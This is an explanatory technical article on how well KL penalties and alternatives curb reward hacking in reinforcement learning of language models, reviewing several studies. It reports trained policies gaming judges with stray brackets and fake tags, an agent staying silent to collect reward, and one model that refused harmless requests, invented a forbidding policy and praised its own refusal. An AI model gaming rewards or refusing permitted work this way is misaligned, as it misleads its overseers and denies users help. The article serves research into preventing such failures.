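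A run that settles before true quality peaks is still better than one that goes far past the peak. But choosing a β that makes the run settle there requires some measure of true quality, and a developer who has one can also use it to decide when to stop training.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Every run, including those with β = 0, was also subject to PPO's built-in limit on policy changes. This limit slowed the drift from the starting model, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why it seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

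### The 2026 judge experiment

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a similar design with newer models. Their stricter judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to predict those scores without writing out any reasoning. On ordinary answers, it agreed closely with the stricter judge (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement).

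They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to get high scores from the smaller judge, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies showed similar reward hacking at every weight. Even with weights above 0.01, they could score well with the smaller judge while doing badly with the stricter one.

These weights may have been too small to matter. The training method, GRPO, divides each answer's reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, so at β = 0.1 the penalty for each nat of divergence is a tenth of a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is one point, a gain of four points offsets the penalty for 40 nats. A model could switch to always giving a kind of answer that the reference gives once in a million attempts and diverge from it by only 13.8 nats.

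The range includes an ordinary setting, 0.05, which *REBEL* (2024) used as the KL coefficient for PPO and several other methods on a summarisation task. However, *REBEL* subtracted the penalty from the reward model's raw score, so the same coefficient does not imply an equally strong penalty in both papers. Liu and colleagues tested only one policy and one judge in this comparison, and did not report how far each run moved from the reference. Their result shows that commonly used weights can fail, but not what a much larger weight would have done.

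The stricter judge was also flawed. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained without a KL penalty against a judge that reasoned before scoring. The model learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. The stricter judge gave these answers very high scores. A KL penalty could therefore look effective in such a test while the model exploited a weakness that both judges shared.

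### Where the penalty did prevent a collapse

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a case where the KL penalty made a large difference. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. Either a fixed rule checked each answer, or a language model with 1.5 billion parameters compared it with the correct one and scored it from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the models in training learned to fool the language-model judge with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags.

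The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved.

| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

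With the larger model and the judge, training failed almost completely without the KL penalty but clearly improved on the starting model with it. With the fixed rule, the smaller model did eight percentage points worse with the penalty than without it. Only the smaller model's results are averages over several runs.

The last column shows their alternative, *gradient regularisation*. It does not penalise distance from the reference at all. The learner maximises

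J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength. A large gradient means that a slight change in the model would change the reward a great deal.

Suppose adding a stray bracket raises an answer's score from 1 to 5. The bracket doesn't improve the answer, so the jump must be the judge's error. Ackermann and colleagues argue that many exploits depend on such sharp jumps, and that a model in a flatter region is more likely to have earned its reward by giving better answers. They prove a link between flatness and reward accuracy under assumptions that do not quite fit language models, such as continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually between similar answers.

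To find the direction that reduces the gradient, the learner computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes it again on the same answers. In the mathematics experiments, this raised the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. The increase was negligible because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

They also tested the methods on general instructions, with a reward model trained on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano. They tuned each method's strength separately and stopped every run early. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the results with reference answers.

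| Win rate (per cent) | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Runs with a KL penalty did better than runs without one at every size, even though both stopped early. This is hard to reconcile with Gao's finding that a penalty only has the same effect as early stopping. The difference may come from the training settings, as Gao and colleagues warned it could.

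Gradient regularisation can miss a consistent error in the reward. If a judge overrates *all* long answers, small changes will not produce a sharp jump, and the method could even steer the model towards the error. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not see it happen in their experiments, where the largest model had only 3 billion parameters.

### Measuring distance inside the reward model

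A KL penalty applies to any change in token probabilities, whether or not it affects quality. For example, it penalises a model for switching from "large" to "big", although the switch makes no difference to readers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes penalising changes in features that matter to human preferences.

Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each answer into a short list of numbers. Training rewards it for keeping information that predicts which answer people prefer, and penalises it for keeping anything else. This design is called an *information bottleneck*. Miao and colleagues then record where the reference model's answers fall in this compressed space, and charge a new answer for its distance from them:

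penalty = γ √[(s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)]

Here, s is the new answer's list of numbers, m is the average list for the reference model's answers, and Σ describes how those lists vary. The formula measures distance relative to how much the reference answers usually vary in each direction. If they have a standard deviation of 2 along one direction and 0.1 along another, a shift of 1 counts as 0.5 in the first and 10 in the second.

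Miao and colleagues found that answers GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently far from the reference answers in InfoRM's internal representation. This held across four language models and 15 datasets, but not in the internal representation of an ordinary reward model. The method therefore depends on how well InfoRM's bottleneck works, and it cannot penalise an exploit that InfoRM represents as a normal answer.

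The researchers compared their new penalty with a KL penalty on Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, using InfoRM as the reward model in both cases. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred answers from the models trained with the new penalty in 51 to 57 per cent of comparisons, and answers from those trained with the KL penalty in 13 to 17 per cent. The lead was much smaller on harmlessness prompts, at 30 to 33 per cent against 24 to 28 per cent.

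Their results also show how a KL penalty affects policies trained with an ordinary reward model. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons that these policies lost to a common opponent, a policy trained with InfoRM and no penalty.

| Language model | Helpfulness, no penalty | Helpfulness, KL | Harmlessness, no penalty | Harmlessness, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.5 | 64.4 | 63.6 | 34.9 |
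| Llama 3 8B | 40.5 | 63.1 | 69.2 | 25.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.5 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.1 | 62.1 | 69.7 | 29.7 |

The KL penalty reduced losses on harmlessness by almost half or more for every model. On helpfulness, it made results worse in two cases and modestly better in the other two. Some of the gain in harmlessness may come from preserving the starting model's caution rather than from preventing exploits.

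### What developers do in practice

Many developers now leave the penalty out when a program can check the answer. Ackermann and colleagues cite the technical reports for GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, as examples. Developers usually do this to let the model move further from its starting point, since the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. However, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reports that it kept the penalty for Kimi to stabilise training.

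The case for omitting the KL penalty is weaker when the reward comes from a reward model or a judge, because a language model can exploit these more easily. Liu and colleagues still omitted the penalty by default in their judge experiments because it did not improve performance.

A third option is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current model. A separate 2025 paper, also by a Liu and colleagues, introduced these *reference resets* to stop the penalty from dominating the reward as the model moved away from the reference. It reset the reference when the reward stopped rising. Ackermann and colleagues instead reset it at fixed intervals and tested this on summarisation, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The figures are win rates against reference summaries.

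| Language model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 82.0 |

In theory, resetting the reference is equivalent to weakening the penalty, but for the smaller Pythia model, no fixed penalty weight β matched the results of resetting. Ackermann and colleagues think this is because, within each round, the gradient keeps shrinking after the reward levels off, as the model settles into a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate. The next round then starts from that region.

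Resets are not reliably better, though. In the instruction-following experiment, they did slightly worse than a fixed reference at 1.5 billion parameters and clearly worse at 3 billion, with win rates of 49.2 and 52.8 per cent. They also remove any fixed limit on how far the policy can move from the original model.

### Forgetting is a separate problem

Even a perfect reward for mathematics doesn't measure whether a model can still write a polite letter or refuse a dangerous request. Training on one task can erode such abilities, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. A KL penalty may therefore be worth having to limit forgetting, even if it does little against reward hacking.

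Distance from the starting model seems to predict how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that reinforcement learning forgot less for similar performance on the new task. The KL divergence from the base model explained the difference. In a small image-classification task, a given divergence meant the same amount of forgetting under either method. The paper measured this divergence on the new task, so developers need no data from the old ones.

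Safety behaviour appears to follow the same pattern. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned language models on school mathematics, using settings that ranged from gentle to aggressive, then scored them for safety and helpfulness. Both scores fell as the divergence grew. Helpfulness dropped consistently once the divergence reached about 0.3 nats per token, which is 60 nats over a 200-token answer. Larger models lost less at a given divergence, so a limit that suits one model may be too strict or too loose for another.

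*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on KL alone. It trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer science questions, and measured the damage to *circuits*, the groups of internal components that support its existing skills. Supervised fine-tuning learned the new task faster than reinforcement learning, but disrupted these circuits more and caused more forgetting. The divergence between the models' outputs did not fully account for the forgetting, perhaps because two models can give similar answers to science questions even if one has lost more of the circuits it needs for other tasks. This evidence comes from a single small model.

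### A weak safeguard, or a badly chosen one?

These experiments may show that the penalty is a weak safeguard against a flawed reward. In Gao's experiment, it gave no better trade-off than stopping early, and in the judge experiment it made no visible difference. The opposing view is that developers set the penalty too low or measure the wrong distance.

An example shows why the setting matters. Suppose 90 per cent of the reference model's answers are ordinary and 10 per cent are better and score one point higher. One answer in a million contains an exploit that the judge scores four points above an ordinary answer. The table applies the exponential tilt described earlier, with β in points per nat.

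| β | Better answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 58% |
| 0.1 | almost none | almost 100% |

With a penalty weight of β = 0.5, the model gives better answers much more often and rarely exploits the reward. At 0.25, exploits make up more than half of the answers, and at 0.1 they make up nearly all of them. A test limited to weights of 0.1 and below would show similar hacking throughout, much as Liu and colleagues found. This supports the view that their weights were too low, although their published results cannot confirm it.

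But choosing the right β requires knowing roughly how rare the exploits are and how highly the judge scores them. If the exploit scored eight points above an ordinary answer instead of four, it would make up 84 per cent of answers even at β = 0.5. The penalty also affects an exploit and an excellent answer equally if they are equally rare and get the same score, so a β large enough to suppress the exploit would suppress the excellent answer too.

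The argument that KL measures the wrong distance concerns this second weakness. Gao and colleagues note that a model's KL can increase greatly without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour. They also found that choosing the best of several answers from an unchanged model reaches a given gold score with far less KL than reinforcement learning does, so the same KL can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation.

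In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) study the direction in which training moves the model's parameters. In their mathematics experiments, this direction changed much more in runs that led to reward hacking than in clean runs. They therefore project each update onto directions taken from a clean reference. The projection delayed the exploitation of shortcuts, but it requires a source of clean updates.

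Miao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that another distance measure can work better than KL, because they changed only the penalty and kept the same reward model. Ackermann's comparisons also favour an alternative to the KL penalty, since gradient regularisation beat it in every setting shown above. However, both teams relied partly on other language models to judge quality, and the 2026 judge experiment shows how badly such judges can be fooled.

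Developers can also correct the reward as the language model changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly retrains the reward model, giving more weight to the comparisons most relevant to the current policy. Tuning β improved ordinary PPO's true score, but no value of β matched the results of training with the corrected reward model, either in the best score or in the score at a given distance from the baseline policy.

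*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read sampled answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on outside tests. The bad habits spread to most answers and even to the trained model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. Adding the penalties allowed training to continue for longer and gave better results. The method can penalise only habits that the language model detects, whereas a KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference, including exploits nobody has identified.

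## When closeness does not guarantee safe outcomes

Much of the disagreement about language models is over how strong the KL penalty should be, but in some situations no penalty strength is enough to guarantee safe outcomes. This can happen when the reward contains rare but enormous errors, when a small change in actions leads to very different outcomes, or when the reference policy only imitates the people whose behaviour the designer trusts.

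### Rare but enormous reward errors

In the previous section's example, the judge overrated an exploit by four points, and β = 0.5 kept the exploit rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's errors have no upper limit and very large errors are common enough, a policy can reach any proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference shrinks to zero.

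Their construction picks a high score t and raises the share of answers that score above t to c/t, where c is the desired gain. All other answers become slightly rarer in proportion. Since each favoured answer scores more than t, together they add about c or more to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln[(c/t) / (share of answers above t under the reference)]

As t rises, c/t falls but the logarithm grows, because the reference policy produces such answers less often. The net effect depends on how quickly high scores become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. The table shows the KL divergence for a gain of at least 10 points under a heavy-tailed and a light-tailed distribution.

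| Score t | New share of answers above t | KL if the reference share is 1/t³ (heavy) | KL if it is e⁻ᵗ (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, even a KL penalty with β = 1,000 would subtract only 0.3 points for the policy in the last row. The exponential tilt, which gives the best policy under a KL penalty, does not exist here because its normalising constant Z is infinite. In the light-tailed case, gaining 10 points requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats, so a penalty can prevent it.

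If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference cannot actually be much better than the reference. The learner can therefore earn unlimited proxy reward without any real improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Harm is also possible, since the extreme answers could be very bad.

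Changing the optimisation method does not necessarily help. Picking at random among answers that score above a threshold has the same weakness if the error in the score is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true quality of the chosen answers returns to the reference's average, because errors produce almost all very high scores. A quantilizer would still limit harm, but making it more selective would bring little benefit.

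The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them, since they are one family of high-scoring policies among many. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely let both the reward and the KL divergence grow, which could improve true quality. They are more worried about a hard KL limit. In a simple model, a learner at the limit scores highest by sacrificing quality for more extreme exploits, though Kwa and colleagues do not prove that this happens in general.

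A bounded reward removes the problem, because a judge that scores answers from 0 to 9 cannot overrate one by a million points. But bounding a reward can introduce another error. If a designer clips the profits used to reward a stock-trading program, the program receives the same reward for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

### When the penalty does work

Weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if true quality has no upper bound and if the error and true quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other. Without independence, this result can fail even if the error averages zero at every level of quality.

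Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality follows a standard bell curve. The reward equals true quality except when quality is between −1 and 1, where it includes a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Answers that score above 6 because of this error outnumber those whose true quality is above 6 by more than a million to one. However high the threshold, the average true quality of the selected answers stays below about 1.

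Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, produce heavy-tailed scores. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. So did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random sequences were heavy-tailed.

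Random samples rarely include extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead give only answers that score in the top 1 in 630,000 of its ordinary answers.

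This suggests that heavy tails are not the main problem with these reward models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. It also leaves the over-optimisation in Gao's experiment unexplained. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer, so the features it overrates also make answers worse. A light-tailed reward model can therefore still be exploited, and the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on such models works as well as it does.

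### Similar actions, different outcomes

A penalty on chi-squared divergence can limit the heavy-tailed exploits that a KL penalty allows. In the table above, the policy that scores above 1,000 in 1 per cent of its answers has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the reference, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. If the proxy reward has a finite standard deviation σ under the reference, a policy with chi-squared divergence χ² can raise the average proxy reward by at most σ√χ².

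Laidlaw and colleagues recommend this divergence but apply it to occupancy measures instead of action probabilities, because similar actions can lead to very different states, as happens in their diabetes simulator.

Suppose the hospital's controller can close the heating circuit in one wing, and nobody can reopen it until spring. Each hour that the circuit is open, the reference policy closes it with probability 1 per cent and the new policy with probability 2 per cent. The policies are only 0.004 nats apart in each of those hours, but at γ = 0.99 the share of discounted time with the circuit closed rises from 50 to 66 per cent. If the proxy rewards the energy saved and ignores the frozen pipes, the learner gains a lot for a very small penalty.

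Increasing β does not solve this in general. With a horizon ten times as long and closing probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, the hourly divergence falls to 0.0004 nats, but the share of time with the circuit closed rises by about as much as before. Using a similar example, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any penalty based on KL, chi-squared or a related divergence between action probabilities, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference on the penalised objective but does worse on the true reward.

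When a chatbot writes a single reply, the KL divergence between action probabilities, summed over the tokens, equals the divergence between outcomes, because each sequence of tokens leads to exactly one text. The two differ once the model uses tools or holds a conversation, since the replies it gets are outside its control.

### Correlated proxies

A penalty on occupancy can provide a guarantee if the proxy is reasonable. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. Average speed in the traffic simulator is an r-correlated proxy.

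For any policy that avoids state-action pairs the reference never visits, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement over the reference in average reward per step, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has a variance of 1 − r². If the policy changes, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise in the remainder's average to the square root in the formula. Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from the part that follows the true reward.

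Suppose r is 0.8, χ² is 0.25 and the proxy gain is 0.4. The square-root term is then 0.3, so the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If r were only 0.5, the square-root term would be about 0.43, and the formula would allow a small loss.

To maximise the bound, the learner subtracts σ√(1 − r²) × √χ² from its proxy reward. A better proxy allows a weaker penalty, but the weight σ√(1 − r²) falls slowly at first as the correlation r rises. It is 0.95σ at a correlation of 0.3, 0.60σ at 0.8 and 0.14σ at 0.99, so the penalty can be light only when the proxy is very good.

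The bound prevents reward hacking but does not guarantee improvement. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards, yet no policy has a bound above zero. A learner that relied only on the bound would therefore keep the reference policy.

### Results with occupancy penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the approach in five environments. Besides the traffic and glucose simulators, where the glucose proxy favours cheap treatment over health, they used:

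- a pandemic simulator whose proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns
- a chatbot with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward
- a grid where a robot waters tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appear watered

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

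| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Policies trained without a penalty did much worse than the reference policy in every task. Action-level KL prevented most of that damage, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks it left the policy no better than the reference, within the variation between runs. The occupancy penalty helped most in the glucose task, where it closed 86 per cent of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 11 per cent in the pandemic task. For the chatbot, the difference between KL and chi-squared was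 well within the noise.

These results are somewhat optimistic for every method, because choosing the best coefficient required the true reward. The occupancy penalty did worse than action-level KL in the traffic environment when it compared only the states visited and ignored the actions.

### Estimating how far outcomes have moved

Action-level KL is easy to calculate because both policies' action probabilities are available. The occupancy measures are unknown, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a *discriminator*, a network that distinguishes the learner's states and actions from the reference's. They compute the penalty from its output, which for a perfect discriminator is the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies.

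Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the original program barely trained the discriminator. In the traffic simulator, its loss stayed near 1.4, about what a network gets by always giving even odds (2 ln 2, or 1.39). With many more updates per round, the loss fell below 0.2. The better discriminator reduced visits to states that the reference policy never reached, but the learned policy's true reward improved in two of the four test environments and fell in the other two.

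Liu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. In the glucose and pandemic simulators, longer training barely reduced the discriminator's loss. The discriminator found no states in either simulator that the reference had never visited, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed rare ones. The proxy is least reliable in such unvisited states.

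### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues also changed the objective. Their learner considers every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and maximises its gain under the worst of them. This gain has an exact formula:

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the earlier example with r = 0.8, this guarantees a true gain of 0.14 instead of 0.125. The correlation alone cannot guarantee more, because some reward in the set gives exactly this gain.

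The next table compares this robust method with Laidlaw's occupancy penalty in Liu's own runs. The worst-case columns give the gain over the reference, in standard deviations, under the worst reward. They leave out states that the reference never visits, where the reward could be arbitrarily bad.

| Environment | True reward: reference | Occupancy penalty | Robust | Worst case: occupancy penalty | Robust |
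|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The robust method had a better worst case in all five environments, but a lower true reward in three of them. The reference policy's worst case is zero, so the best solution's worst case can't be negative. The robust method's worst cases were all negative, so the trained policies evidently fell well short of the best solution, and none of them was guaranteed to beat the reference.

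The method did better under a stronger assumption, that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features in the proxy, such as speed and acceleration. This leaves far fewer possible rewards. The version that used this assumption had a worst-case gain of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, and it earned more true reward than the general robust method in both. Its worst-case gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the true reward could also include features missing from the proxy.

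Both approaches need a value for the correlation r, which a designer cannot calculate without the true reward. In the traffic task, the robust method earned more true reward than the reference policy when r was assumed to be 0.3 or 0.4, but less at the other seven values from 0.1 to 0.9. A hospital could estimate r by having experts score a sample of its recorded decisions. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval.

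### A reference policy that only imitates

Even if the distance measure is suitable, the baseline policy may not be the one people trust. A hospital might trust its caretaker, but the learner can measure distance only from a model of the caretaker. Language-model developers face the same problem, because their baseline is a network that predicts human text.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Two policies can each be close to a third even when the divergence from one to the other is infinite. Suppose the caretaker never shuts off the boiler in a frost, while the imitator does so 1 per cent of the time. The KL divergence from the caretaker to the imitator, which cloning minimises, is only 0.01 nats. A learner that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite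 divergence from the caretaker, because the learner sometimes shuts off the boiler in a frost and the caretaker never does.

More data would reduce the 1 per cent in ordinary frosts, but new situations are harder to handle. Suppose there has never been a power cut during a frost. The records could mean that the caretaker always keeps the wards warm, or that the caretaker keeps them warm until the first power cut in a frost and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Both explanations fit every record equally well, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other, and a careful imitator must give the second some probability.

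Cohen and colleagues prove a general result for an idealised imitator that considers every explanation a computer program could express and favours shorter programs. Once something unprecedented happens, there is a policy with nearly the highest possible reward whose total KL divergence from the imitator is limited over the rest of its life. The limit depends mainly on how short a program can describe the event and the reward. For example, if one explanation takes 20 more bits than another, it has about a millionth of the other's weight. When the shorter explanation has nearly all the weight, a learner can switch to behaving as the longer one predicts and continue indefinitely, with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats.

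The limit does not depend directly on the amount of training data. As experience accumulates, the simplest surprises happen, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Limiting total variation instead of KL would be worse, because even with a perfect copy of the caretaker as the reference, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward.

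Real language models are not ideal imitators, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model would leave similar openings. An agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, wrote the student's side and also served as the reference policy. The agent received more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. A fixed penalty per token had proved hard to tune, so the researchers built a firm limit on divergence from Mixtral into the agent's network, set at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

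The agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply was scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the agent's KL budget. After that, Mixtral also assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the divergence per token was lower. A policy's behaviour can therefore change completely while its average divergence per token stays small.

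GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons, and above the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from human behaviour even though it stayed within 10 nats of the original model.

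The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence drew little penalty because it is a simple pattern, but the agent did not wait for an unprecedented event or find a clever plan to maximise reward. The idealised imitator cannot be built, and real networks may rule out strange behaviour that the idealised version would have to consider. Cohen and colleagues reply that if perfectly careful reasoning has this weakness, designers should not expect better imitators to remove it.

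### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

Suppose two explanations remain plausible after a power cut.

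| | Keep heating | Shut off the boiler | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 100% | 0% | – |
| Explanation B | 30% | 70% | – |
| Ordinary average, equal weights | 65% | 35% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 30% | 0% | 70% |

If the true explanation is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the demonstrator. Actions the demonstrator would never take keep zero probability. The designer can make the set as likely as desired to always contain the true explanation by keeping more explanations, but the imitator then asks for help more often. The probability of a request still falls towards zero over time.

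Nobody can yet run this imitator, because it has to consider too many explanations. A group of separately trained networks could replace the full set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same explanation. Someone also has to be available to answer the imitator. A hospital could keep a caretaker on call, but a similar arrangement would be hard to provide for a chatbot with millions of users.

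### Faults in the reference policy itself

A perfect copy of the baseline policy would have the same faults. Cohen and colleagues assume only that the demonstrator avoids the outcomes the designer fears, and their method does not protect against any others. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee is also relative to the baseline. If the baseline falls short of the best possible policy, the new policy may fall short by the same amount, minus whatever gain the bound guarantees.

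Suppose the current controller leaves one small ward too cold on 6 per cent of nights, and the reward has no term for that ward. If cold and warm nights there earn the same reward, a KL penalty keeps the new controller's share of cold nights at 6 per cent. If underheating the ward saves energy, the share rises above 6 per cent. A stronger penalty would hold it closer to 6 per cent, but not below.
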